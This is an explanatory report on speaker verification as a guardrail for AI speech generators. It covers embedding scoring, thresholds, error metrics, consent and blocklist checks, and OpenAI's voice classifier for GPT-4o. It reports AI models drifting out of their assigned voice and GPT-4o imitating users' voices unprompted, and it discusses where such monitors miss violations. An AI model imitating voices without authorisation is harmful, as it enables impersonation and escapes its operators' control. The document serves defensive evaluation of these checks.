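# How reliable speaker verification is as a guardrail on generated audio

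## What is a voice guardrail, and how does speaker verification work?

Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether the same person is speaking in two pieces of audio. Banks and government offices have used it for years to check callers. It is now also one way for companies that run speech generators (programs that turn text or a conversation into spoken audio) to build a voice guardrail. A voice guardrail is an automatic check that blocks generated speech when its voice breaks an identity rule. Such a rule may allow the generator to speak only in certain approved voices, or ban it from speaking in the voices of particular people.

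A voice assistant that should answer in one preset voice can switch to another partway through a conversation. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) describes this in an openly available assistant that developers had fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on new voices. When users typed their questions, the answers stayed almost perfectly in voice, with a similarity of 0.995 to the voice's own average. When users spoke their questions, similarity fell to 0.81 for one voice and 0.74 for another. The original model kept its voice on the same spoken questions, so the fine-tuning caused the drift. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also reports rare test cases in which the model imitated the user's voice.

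No one can listen to every answer an assistant gives, so the operator needs a way to score how much the voice in each answer sounds like someone else, and a rule based on that score.

### From two recordings to a decision

The process starts with enrolment, which uses reference recordings of the voice that later speech must match (or, for a banned voice, must not match). *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026), a proposal for policing authorised voice cloning, describes the usual sequence, in which a model turns the reference clip into a stored voiceprint, then turns each new clip into a second voiceprint to compare with the first. The amount of reference speech varies, and *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) enrols each speaker from 12 to 60 seconds of speech.

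The voiceprint is a speaker embedding, a list of a few dozen to several hundred numbers that a model computes from speech. Designers build the model to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and very different lists for recordings of different people. The individual numbers rarely correspond to a trait that a person could name, such as pitch or accent, so voiceprints are compared as whole lists.

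To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, most systems take the cosine of the angle between them. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), a recent verification model, uses the standard formula:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of the list when drawn as an arrow. For two short lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the match score is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the score, because the arrow still points in the same direction. Dehak, Kenny and colleagues (2011), in *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification*, discarded length because they believed it mostly carried information about the recording session and the telephone line rather than the speaker.

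The last step compares the match score with a threshold. Two recordings count as the same speaker if their score is above the threshold and as different speakers if it is below. An operator chooses the threshold by scoring many pairs of recordings whose speakers are known and looking at the mistakes. These are either false matches, where the verifier treats two different speakers as the same, or false non-matches, where it treats two recordings of one speaker as different speakers. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Researchers usually rank verifiers by the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches occur at the same rate. A guardrail may use a different threshold.

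*Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish speech generator from the company PatientDesk AI, describes a test of the company's verifier on 13 consenting speakers, with 84 pairs of recordings from the same person and 2,460 pairs from different people. It reports that, at a threshold of 0.45, the verifier rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostor pairs, or 11 pairs. The 0.5% cannot be a plain count of the 84 same-person pairs, because a single failure among them would be 1.2%. Thirteen speakers is also a small sample. In a live trial, a different person's reading scored 0.20, far below the threshold.

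A match score is not a percentage of certainty, and a threshold set for one system can't be reused in another. A similarity of 0.74 was a sign of trouble in the Qwen3-Omni test, where developers compared a synthetic voice with more output from the same generator. The same score would easily pass the Turkish check, because that check compares human recordings made on separate occasions. In documentation for an earlier verification service, Microsoft gave 0.5 as the default threshold and advised customers to find their own by testing on their data.

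Speaker verification can also add delay. *HyVox* (2026), a design for low-power voice chips, treats a single three-second window of speech as a noisy estimate of the speaker. It builds the reference by averaging the embeddings of 29 overlapping windows cut from 60 seconds of speech. For new speech it averages three windows at a time, so the first decision arrives after nine seconds and another follows every three seconds. A guardrail that worked this way on a live conversation would have to hold back nine seconds of speech or let them go out unchecked.

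### How the models learn to tell voices apart

An embedding model has to separate differences caused by the speaker from those caused by the microphone, the room, the words or the mood. Researchers usually train a neural network to identify the speaker in labeled recordings of human speech. They then discard the part that outputs names and use the output of a layer just before it as the embedding. For the network to identify thousands of people correctly, that layer has to capture what distinguishes them, and its output is also useful for people who were not in the training data.

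The i-vector, the oldest family still commonly referenced, is made differently. Dehak and colleagues measured how the sound of a recording differs from a general statistical model of speech, and compressed the result into 400 numbers. This step needs no speaker labels and treats every recording as if it came from a different person. They used labels afterwards to correct for differences between sessions.

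Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018), in *X-Vectors*, trained a neural network to classify speakers from chunks of audio about three seconds long. Its early layers process short slices of sound, and a pooling layer takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole recording, so a clip of any length produces a list of numbers of the same length. The researchers also added copies of the training recordings with noise, music, chatter or echo mixed in, which made the embeddings more robust.

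In *ECAPA-TDNN*, Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020) refined that design. When their network pools a recording, it gives some moments more weight than others. It sets these weights separately for each feature, because the distinctive qualities of a person's vowels and consonants appear at different moments. They trained it on 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity clips from YouTube, and its embeddings have 192 numbers. The model is still a common default. *Alania-2* uses ECAPA embeddings to measure how closely its voice clones (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person) resemble the original voices.

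The newest family of speaker verification models starts from a speech encoder already trained on unlabelled audio, typically by filling in masked stretches of sound. Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, used an encoder of roughly 600 million parameters, trained on 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages. They added a small module that produces embeddings, then trained the whole model on labelled speakers. The larger version of ECAPA-TDNN has about 15 million parameters, so the compute needed to run the newer model on every second of generated speech is a reasonable concern. They later cut the encoder by about 80% with little loss of accuracy on the standard test.

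*Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) also reviews methods that train without speaker labels by treating two excerpts of one recording as the same voice, though fine-tuning with labels gives the best results. With or without labels, the training speech comes from people, in telephone calls, interviews and online video, whereas a guardrail applies the model to generated speech.

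A general-purpose AI model that accepts audio is a poor substitute for a dedicated speaker verification system. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave six such models pairs of VoxCeleb recordings and asked how confident they were that the speaker was the same. On the basic test, the best of them, an audio version of GPT-4o, had an equal error rate (EER) of 22.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash had 45.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The paper's ECAPA-TDNN, a dedicated system, had 0.89%. Most of the general-purpose models identified the speaker's gender correctly more than 90% of the time, but that isn't enough to distinguish speakers of the same gender. Training a small language model to use ECAPA embeddings lowered its EER to 1.87%.

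### Questions that verification does not answer

Speaker identification determines which of several enrolled people an unknown voice belongs to, while verification checks only whether a voice matches one given reference. The two often run in sequence. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, the identifier picks the closest enrolled speaker, and the verifier then accepts or rejects that candidate, since the closest speaker may still be the wrong one. For GPT-4o, OpenAI treated identification as a separate privacy problem and trained the model to refuse to name people from their voices.

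Speech recognition identifies the words spoken, so a guardrail that checks only a transcript would pass a harmless sentence in a voice copied without permission. The older Microsoft service returned "accept" only if the caller had spoken the right passphrase and the voice was similar enough, but its score measured only the voice.

Synthetic-speech detection tests whether a machine produced the audio. In January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that a classifier from ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech generation, had rated a faked recording of President Biden an 84% match with the company's own technology. That score was about the tool used to make the recording, not whose voice it was. This kind of detector is of little help as a guardrail on a generator's output, because permitted and forbidden speech are both synthetic.

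Another check uses no reference. In *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare successive segments of one clip to detect speaker drift, an unintended change of voice during generated speech. This check would miss a clip that is in the wrong voice throughout, because its segments would match each other.

### Allowlist, blocklist and consent checks

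An allowlist check blocks any voice that does not match an approved one. It suits an assistant with a preset voice. OpenAI runs one on GPT-4o, though it describes the component only as a standalone output classifier. The approved voice need not belong to a real person. The built-in voices in *Alania-2*, for example, were designed and have no real owner. In that case, "same speaker" means "same voice as the reference".

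A blocklist check rejects any clip whose voice matches a protected person's and allows all others. ElevenLabs says its "No-Go" voices technology stops users from generating the voices of hundreds of political figures and celebrities. If a company does this by speaker verification, it must compare each clip with every protected voice, and each comparison adds another chance of a false match.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a research guardrail that detects restricted voices with a small classifier trained on top of ECAPA-TDNN, rather than by scoring a clip against stored references. The classifier outputs a score for each category, such as a celebrity's or a child's voice, and each category has its own threshold. A separate component screens the transcript. The operator can then write rules that depend on both results, for instance to block a public figure's voice only when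 the words are misinformation, and can apply them to a sample before cloning or to the finished speech before delivery.

The consent check tests, before a voice is cloned, whether it belongs to the person giving permission. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* requires a recorded statement of consent, which is also used to verify that the person consenting is the speaker in the training recordings. An older Microsoft post, *Are you talking to me?*, names speaker verification as the technology used for this comparison.

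A fixed statement is weak because it is the same every time. PatientDesk AI instead asks the speaker to read a random sentence, drawn from about three million combinations, which expires after 15 minutes. Speechify, another speech company, used to accept a name and an email address as proof of consent but switched that option off in September 2026. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement, in which the speaker reads out a phrase that the company has just issued. The system returns one error if the speaker misreads the phrase and a different one if the recording is not of the voice to be cloned.

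Consent checks also reject some genuine speakers. *Voice verification*, a help page from the custom-voice provider Runway, advises users who keep failing to check that they used the same microphone for both recordings, with similar background noise and the same tone and pacing. Differences in these conditions are the usual causes of a false non-match.

### The same error can be harmless or serious

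A guardrail can make two kinds of error. It can miss a forbidden voice and let it through, or raise a false alarm and block a permitted one. Whether a given verifier error causes a miss or a false alarm depends on the check.

| Check | A false match causes | A false non-match causes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | a miss: an unapproved voice passes as the approved one | a false alarm: the check blocks the approved voice |
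| Blocklist | a false alarm: the check blocks a voice that only resembles a protected one | a miss: a protected person's voice gets through |
| Consent | a miss: one person gives permission for another's voice | a false alarm: the voice's owner cannot give permission |

A made-up example shows how this affects the choice of threshold. An assistant must keep to one preset voice, and the guardrail scores three clips against the reference. A calm sentence in the preset voice scores 0.82, a whispered sentence in the same voice scores 0.58, and a sentence in a different but similar voice scores 0.63.

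At a threshold of 0.50, all three clips pass, including the different voice, which is a miss. At 0.70, the guardrail blocks the different voice but also the whisper, which is a false alarm. No threshold gets all three right, because the different voice scores higher than the whisper. Speaking style can realistically change scores this much. In *Alania-2*, an instruction to speak in a particular style lowered a voice's similarity to its plain version from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80.

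Suppose the same scores came from comparing the clips with the voice of a protected person, whom the generator must never imitate. At a threshold of 0.50, the guardrail blocks all three clips, including the sentence in the different voice, which is now a false alarm. At 0.70, it blocks only the calm sentence and lets the whispered imitation through. An operator who wants fewer misses therefore raises the threshold in an allowlist check and lowers it in a blocklist check. A generator subject to both rules may well need two thresholds, even if one embedding model produces all the scores.

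## Who uses such checks, and what results have they published?

The most detailed public account of a voice guardrail in a working product appears to be OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT's voice mode. The card, a safety report released with the model, describes an allowlist check and gives two accuracy figures for it. Since then, companies that clone voices have described how they check consent, and YouTube has started to search uploaded videos for imitated voices, but error rates are much harder to find.

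### GPT-4o sometimes answered in the user's voice

GPT-4o produces speech directly and can copy a voice from a short clip. OpenAI used this ability to create ChatGPT's preset voices. The system message, which holds the instructions the model receives before the conversation starts, includes a sample of the chosen voice. The model should answer in that voice, but the user's voice is also in the conversation, so the model could copy that voice instead.

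In rare cases during testing, OpenAI's model imitated the user's voice. In one recording that OpenAI released, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like that of the red teamer (a tester who tries to make a model misbehave). OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as those sent when people cough or talk hands-free in a noisy car. Live conversation also has more turns than typed chat, and more of them arrive cut off or garbled. The link is only a correlation, and OpenAI gives neither a count nor a cause. Still, it suggests that ordinary use can trigger the imitation without anyone trying to clone a voice.

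OpenAI had already announced in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) that GPT-4o would speak only in a few preset voices recorded by professional actors, and that it was developing new classifiers. The system card describes two protections. First, in the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour, every example of a good spoken answer used the voice from the system message. Second, a separate classifier checks the audio while the model is generating it and blocks the output if the speaker does not match the preset voice.

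OpenAI describes the rule in two slightly different ways. It first says the classifier looks for a voice that is not on the approved list, then says the classifier blocks any voice other than the preset chosen for that conversation. The company's tests fit the second, stricter version, because they counted speech in the other preset voices as a deviation. That version is also easier to enforce, because accepting every preset would allow more false matches.

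The check also has to be fast. GPT-4o responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, so a check like the HyVox chip design's, which takes nine seconds to reach a first decision, would be too slow. OpenAI does not report how much of a wrong voice a user might hear before the system blocks it.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI reports that the system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice in internal tests. The tests included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. The company gives the results as precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of real deviations that the classifier caught.

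| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Non-English | 0.95 | 1.0 |

A recall of 1.0 means the classifier missed no deviations in the test. A precision of 0.96 means about 4 in every 100 alarms were false, with the classifier flagging the correct voice. This is different from a 4% false alarm rate, because precision also depends on how many of the test clips were deviations. It would be lower in live use, where deviations are rare.

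OpenAI warns that the system may cut off conversations too often when they are not in English, which it describes in a footnote as a problem of product quality. The warning is consistent with the small difference between the two precision figures. For every 1,000 deviations caught, the English precision of 0.96 means about 42 false alarms, and the non-English precision of 0.95 means about 53, or roughly a quarter more. Both precision figures are rounded, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

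The non-English row also combines roughly 20 of the world's most-spoken languages, and OpenAI notes that performance varies among them. A language in which the classifier often fails might not noticeably lower the average. The red teaming, which involved more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages, provided some evidence of uneven performance. OpenAI reused some of their recordings to test its protections and found discrepancies between languages in what a footnote calls the "speaker match classifier", but it does not name the languages or give the size of the discrepancies.

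That footnote is also the best public clue to how the check works. The name suggests that it compares two voices, as speaker verification does, but OpenAI does not describe the classifier's architecture, reference audio or threshold. The classifier could compare speaker embeddings, or it could be trained on the preset voices, in which case it might behave differently when a new voice is added. The published figures therefore cover one allowlist check, which is probably but not certainly a form of speaker verification.

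OpenAI also doesn't report the number of test clips, which strongly affects how much evidence a perfect score provides. A classifier that misses 3% of deviations on average would still have about a 5% chance of catching all of them in a test with 100 deviations. With 1,000 deviations, a perfect score would be far stronger evidence. OpenAI doesn't give the share of deviations in the test set either, and readers need that share to convert the precision figures into a false alarm rate.

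The biggest gap is that OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" deviation from the system voice, though it defines the system voice itself in a footnote. If the testers left out small changes of voice, the classifier could miss all such changes and still score 100%. The three kinds of test material also differ in difficulty. Another preset voice or a random human recording will often sound nothing like the reference, but a user who already sounds similar to the preset voice is harder to detect. OpenAI does not report results for such users, or separate results for the clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt.

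OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk of unauthorised voices was minimal, but acknowledged that the model still had the underlying weakness. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the classifier. The published results make it plausible that the classifier caught obvious switches to another voice, but they provide little evidence about whether it caught a slow drift or a voice close to the right one.

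In the card, OpenAI also reports anecdotal evidence that background noise, echo, poor input audio and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour in general. Noise from the user's side could make wrong voices more common, for example in a moving car compared with a quiet office. It should not make them much harder to detect, because the classifier examines the generated audio and not the sound from the microphone.

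### Later OpenAI documents give no figures for voice matching

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced a new generation of ChatGPT voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how people inside and outside the company red-teamed the models without system-level protections such as output classifiers. They began before the models had received any safety training and completed two further rounds as the safeguards improved. Impersonation was one of the categories they tested. Based on early results, OpenAI described voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default" and concentrated on other areas, such as sexual content and self-harm.

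This is encouraging, since a generator that rarely breaks the rule leaves less for a guardrail to catch. But the phrase could mean either that the models refused to imitate people or that they tried and did it badly, in which case a later version could do it better. OpenAI does not report how many attempts the testers made, how many succeeded, or whether the testers looked for the unprompted imitation that GPT-4o had shown. A model's refusal to imitate a celebrity on request doesn't show whether it will imitate someone unprompted, for example after a cough.

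The same card contains numbers for other risks, but no equivalent score for keeping to the right voice. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts from real users, the larger model scored 0.82 for its handling of emotional reliance, against 0.88 for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI says that the system checks inputs and outputs for unsafe content during the conversation, and that it can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. It is not clear from the card whether any of those checks compares voices. OpenAI may still be running the 2024 classifier, or may have replaced or dropped it.

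OpenAI's announcement for developers two months earlier, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), is no more specific. It introduced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that other companies can build into their products through an API (a software interface). Classifiers can halt a session that breaks the rules on harmful content, and developers can add their own guardrails, but the announcement does not mention a check on the voice.

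### Consent checks and blocklists at cloning services

An assistant with a handful of preset voices is a fairly simple case, because the operator knows in advance how every permitted voice sounds. A cloning service constantly accepts new voices from its customers and has to decide whether each one is permitted before it has any history with that voice.

In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that can clone a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) argued that any wide release of such technology should include two checks. The first would verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service. The second, a "no-go voice list", would detect and prevent the creation of voices too similar to those of prominent people. At the time, only a small group of partners had access, under terms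 that required the original speaker's explicit consent and barred partners from letting individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio so that it could trace where a clip came from.

A no-go list requires somebody to decide who counts as prominent and how similar a voice must be to be blocked, and OpenAI specified neither in its proposal. Someone who happens to sound like a celebrity could pass the consent check, because the voice is their own, and then fail the blocklist check, because it resembles the celebrity's. A stricter similarity threshold protects celebrities better but turns away more of these customers. ElevenLabs has to make the same choice for its "No-Go" voices.

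In its Voice Engine post, OpenAI also encouraged phasing out voice-based authentication for bank accounts. That advice is in slight tension with a proposal to verify consent by voice, since a good clone is a problem for both. However, a cloning service can ask for further evidence and usually has more time to decide than a bank with a caller on the line.

OpenAI now offers custom voices to developers, with a consent check much like the one it proposed. Developers must supply two recordings from the same person, one giving consent and one for the model to copy, and according to OpenAI's guide, the service rejects a mismatched speaker. For use with GPT-Live, the sample needs at least five seconds of speech, though OpenAI recommends a recording of 10 to 60 seconds. In the consent recording, the speaker must read a fixed phrase rather than a newly issued one. The phrase is available in 16 languages,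 and any departure from it causes a failure. OpenAI also limits custom voices to eligible customers, who have to go through its sales team. The guide gives no threshold or error rates for the voice comparison.

Developers can also create a voice by describing it in words, an option open to all of OpenAI's API customers. This requires no consent recording, since there is no original speaker to ask, but the voice can still sound like a real person. OpenAI tells developers not to request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and warns that voices may not be unique. A no-go list would be most useful here, because there is no consent check. The guide does not describe such a list and relies instead on instructions to the developer, who may not notice a resemblance.

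Microsoft's personal voice service requires a recorded statement, in the language of the training data, in which the speaker gives their own name and the name of the company that will use the synthetic voice. This is more specific than OpenAI's phrase because it ties the permission to a particular company, so a recording made for one business would be clearly wrong for another. The wording alone does not establish who is speaking, which requires comparing voices, as Microsoft's professional voice service does.

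Speechify's experience shows why that comparison needs testing. In August 2026, Speechify announced in its API documentation that it now checked who was speaking in a consent recording as well as what they said. Until then, an account holder could pass by reading the phrase on someone else's behalf. The error code for a mismatched speaker already existed, and some developers had written software to handle it. According to the announcement, the change was that the code now "fires". Anyone who had read only the list of error codes would have thought the protection was already in place.

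Speechify then made a consent recording compulsory for new voices. Its migration guide says that existing voice identifiers still work as before, so the change does not appear to remove voices that customers created under the old rules. Speechify also has a separate error for recordings that are silent, too short or unreadable. This helps anyone measuring the check, because a bad recording is not a false non-match and counting it as one would inflate the error rate. Speechify's notice and guide explain what triggers each refusal but give no figures on how often the speaker comparison is wrong.

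Some cloning services describe much less. *Custom Voices*, a guide from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, explains how to clone a voice from a clip of up to 120 seconds, with no minimum length. It gives detailed advice on microphones, background noise and speaking style, but doesn't mention a consent recording or a comparison of speakers, and it includes no error rates. Most customers create their voices in xAI's web console, which may ask for more than the guide describes. xAI offers the feature only in the United States, excluding Illinois, and only customers on an enterprise plan can create voices through the API. Each team can have 30 custom voices by default and cannot use another team's voices. These limits reduce the scope for misuse, but they don't establish that the person in the clip agreed to the cloning.

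Even a perfect consent check would cover only the moment when a customer creates a voice. It would not detect the generator later drifting into a different voice, as GPT-4o did. A service that promises to use only approved voices also needs a check on the finished audio. Of the companies discussed here, only OpenAI has published results for such a check, and those are from 2024.

### YouTube looks for imitations after upload

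YouTube does not control the generators behind the audio people upload, so it can only search for imitations once a video has reached its servers. Its likeness detection tool began with faces, and the company announced in September 2026 that it would add voices. In *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, Macdonald (2026) described voice matching as an extra layer intended to make matches more accurate. Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reported that detection of speaking voices would arrive later in the year.

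YouTube began releasing a tool for detecting AI imitations of singing voices on December 4. According to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026), it scans the site for AI-generated content that simulates the voice of an artist who has signed up, and the artist decides whether to request removal. Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, called the technology an industry first but gave no accuracy figures.

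YouTube has published more about how its face tool works, and the voice tools may well work similarly. Creators prove their identity with an official document and a short video of their face, which also serves as a reference. The system then searches each new upload once for the faces of everyone who has enrolled. For voices, according to its help page, YouTube will process audio from a creator's existing videos and may later ask for a voice sample. Those videos could supply hours of reference speech, far more than a consent recording does. They may also include guests and music, and be recorded on several microphones, so YouTube would have to make sure it was enrolling the right person.

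A search like this involves a very large number of comparisons. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), YouTube opened the face tool to every creator aged 18 or over in May 2026, although it is still experimental and unavailable in some countries. If voice detection reaches as many people, even a very low error rate per comparison could produce many false matches.

YouTube also has to determine whether a voice is synthetic, which a guardrail on a generator can ignore. Many of the videos that match a famous singer's voice will contain the real singer. Speaker verification can't separate a real performance from a good imitation, since it is designed to give both a high score. The tool therefore also needs to detect synthetic audio, and its overall accuracy will depend on both parts. The face tool already has this problem. YouTube warns that it may show creators real footage of themselves,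 such as clips from their own videos that other channels have uploaded.

The help page also acknowledges that the tool misses some altered videos, and asks creators to report them. A miss can last a long time because the search happens only once. Rijo adds that the face tool does not scan videos uploaded before a person enrolled. A guardrail on a generator can stop a forbidden clip before anyone hears it, whereas people may watch an imitation on YouTube while the search, the creator's review and the removal request are under way.

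Human review makes false matches less harmful, since a creator can dismiss a video that has nothing to do with them. False matches could do more harm from August 2026, when YouTube introduced likeness claims, which can block a video completely. Rijo lists four grounds on which an uploader can dispute a claim. Two concern possible detection errors: the content was not altered or made with AI, or the claimed content does not appear in the video. The other two are that the person gave explicit consent, and that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest. A more accurate detector would reduce disputes about detection errors but not the others, because a permitted parody can sound exactly like the person it imitates.

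## What does an equal error rate tell us about a guardrail?

Companies publish little about their own voice checks, so most evidence on accuracy comes from research benchmarks, where the usual measure is the equal error rate (EER). On the best-known benchmark, the EER fell from 8.8% to 0.12% in eight years. But a guardrail with a 0.12% EER could still interrupt a tenth of innocent conversations, or be wrong in most of its alarms, depending on its threshold, how rare violations are and how often it checks.

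### Eight years of falling error rates

The benchmark, VoxCeleb1-O, is a list of paired celebrity clips from YouTube. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman built the collection for *VoxCeleb* (2017) and kept the 40 celebrities whose names begin with E for testing. I-vectors, the standard method at the time, had an EER of 8.8%, and the researchers' neural network had 7.8%. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) introduced a much larger training collection, which brought the same type of network down to 5.94% and a deeper one to 3.95%. Desplanques and colleagues reached 0.87% with ECAPA-TDNN in 2020, and Li and colleagues reached 0.12% with w2v-BERT 2.0 in October 2025.

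That last figure depends on several refinements. Li and colleagues' system had an EER of 0.23% after fine-tuning, 0.14% after another round of training on longer clips, and 0.12% after they adjusted the final scores. *Kiwano* (2026), which describes an open-source toolkit for building verifiers, reports EERs of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% for the best models in such toolkits. A company that uses one of those models without modifying it should expect an EER in that range on this test.

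The test is also small for measuring such low rates. According to *Who Do I Sound Like?* (2018), the list has 37,720 pairs, half of them same-speaker pairs. An EER of 0.12% therefore means about 23 false acceptances and 23 false rejections. Even if every pair were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.18%, a range that includes the previous best result of 0.17%.

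An EER depends on the pairs tested as well as on the verifier. Li and colleagues' EER rises to 0.55% on a harder list of pairs, in which both speakers share a nationality and gender. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, report EERs from 0.88% to 5.19% for a single verifier, depending on whether the paired recordings were in the same language.

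### An EER describes only one threshold

Few operators would choose the EER threshold, where the false match and false non-match rates are equal, because one of the two errors usually matters far more. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) measures performance at a stricter threshold, where only 0.1% of different-speaker pairs pass as the same person. It uses about 310,000 same-speaker pairs and a million different-speaker pairs from the 40 VoxCeleb1 test speakers.

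| Verifier | EER | False non-match rate at a 0.1% false match rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| x-vector | 8.4% | 54.7% |

An allowlist check with the ECAPA-TDNN error rates would let through one in 1,000 wrong voices and block about one in 20 clips in the approved voice. With the same error rates, a blocklist check protecting one person would block one in 1,000 other voices and let through about one in 20 clips of that person's voice. A real guardrail's error rates could differ, because these were measured on recordings of people speaking in different videos, and a generator's preset voice may well be more consistent.

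Under the international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, testers should report error rates at stated thresholds, each with a range of uncertainty. Ahmed and Imtiaz found that speaker verification papers more often give an equal error rate (EER) and a detection cost (explained below) as their main results, usually without a range of uncertainty.

Some verifiers can return no decision when the audio is unclear, which lowers their error rate on the remaining pairs. *AMECxSV* (2026), a study of verification across languages, therefore reports the error rates of such systems together with their coverage, the share of pairs on which they made a decision. In a guardrail, someone still has to decide whether an undecided clip should pass.

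### Putting a cost on each error

Researchers use a detection cost function (DCF) to combine the two error rates with their costs and with how often the target speaker appears:

DCF = C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_target)

The "target" is the speaker in the reference recording, and P_target is the share of comparisons in which that person is speaking. P_miss is the false non-match rate and P_fa is the false match rate. C_miss is the cost of one false non-match, and C_fa is the cost of one false match. The first half of the formula is therefore the average cost of failing to recognise the target, and the second half is that of accepting someone else.

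The names are confusing for guardrails, because a "miss" in this formula is a false alarm in an allowlist or consent check. The terms correspond to the three kinds of check as follows:

| Term | Allowlist check | Blocklist check | Consent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_target | share of clips in the approved voice, normally close to 1 | share of clips in the protected voice, normally close to 0 | share of applicants who own the voice |
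| P_miss | how often the guardrail blocks the approved voice | how often the protected voice gets through | how often the check turns the owner away |
| C_miss | cost of interrupting a good answer | harm from an imitation | cost of losing a genuine customer |
| P_fa | how often a wrong voice gets through | how often the guardrail blocks an unprotected voice | how often someone else passes as the owner |
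| C_fa | harm from an unapproved voice | cost of blocking a permitted clip | harm from cloning without permission |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) uses this formula to score its regular evaluations of speaker recognition. In 2024 it set both costs to 1 and used P_target values of 0.01 and 0.005. It then divided the result by the formula's value for accepting every pair or rejecting every pair, whichever was lower. With P_target at 0.01, the final score simplifies to P_miss + 99 × P_fa. A score of 1 means that the verifier is no better than rejecting every pair.

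Desplanques and colleagues used the same error weights, with P_target at 0.01, and their results show how much the threshold matters. At the EER threshold, both error rates are 0.87% and the formula gives 0.87, only slightly better than rejecting everyone. At the best threshold for these weights, they report 0.107, about one-eighth as high, with the same model.

A lower EER doesn't guarantee a lower detection cost either. Li and colleagues' last score adjustment reduced the EER from 0.14% to 0.12% but increased the minimum detection cost from 0.020 to 0.025.

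NIST's values fit a blocklist check in that the target is rare, but they also weight the two errors equally, which an operator would rarely do. *QBFF* (2026), a study of synthetic-speech detection, uses a benchmark's assumptions that 95% of recordings are genuine and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine speaker. Those assumptions are closer to what a consent check might need.

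When violations are rare, blocking can require strong evidence even if a missed violation does far more harm than a wrongly blocked answer. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 breaks the rule, and that letting it through is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a good answer. By the formula, blocking is then the better choice only when the audio is at least ten times as probable under a violation as under permitted speech. If letting the violation through were 10,000 times as harmful, blocking would be the better choice whenever the audio was more probable under a violation than under permitted speech.

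### Calibration turns a score into evidence

A rule such as "ten times as probable" needs scores that express the strength of the evidence, which a cosine similarity of 0.7 doesn't do. Calibration converts raw scores into probabilities or likelihood ratios, using pairs whose speakers are known. *QBFF* gives the standard test for probabilities, which is that about 90% of the recordings a detector rates as 90% likely to be genuine should be genuine. In speaker verification, the likelihood ratio compares how probable the audio is if the speakers are the same with how probable it is if they are different. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) describes calibration more practically, as the ability to set a threshold that minimises the expected error.

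The equal error rate (EER) does not measure how well a guardrail works at a fixed threshold. If a software update added 0.2 to every match score, the EER would stay the same because the scores would still be in the same order. But a guardrail with its threshold fixed at 0.7 would treat many more voices as matches.

NIST tests calibration by comparing two costs. The minimum cost comes from the best threshold anyone could have picked after seeing the answers, and the actual cost comes from the threshold the formula sets in advance. Any gap between the two is due to poor calibration. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the top audio systems were well calibrated, even though the test mixed languages and compared telephone calls with video. However, the teams had the advantage of recordings from NIST of 20 other people, made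 under the same conditions as the test.

Calibration can fail when conditions change. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting fake audio, reports that calibrating one detector on a development set reduced the actual cost on that set from 0.741 to 0.283, but on the separate evaluation set only from 0.887 to 0.723. According to the paper, overfitting or a mismatch between training and test data often destroys calibration in practice. An operator who calibrates a verifier on human recordings and then applies it to generated speech creates this kind of mismatch. Calibrating on labelled output from the generator itself would be safer, although it might have to be repeated for a new voice or a new version of the generator.

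### Illustration 1: most alarms are false when violations are rare

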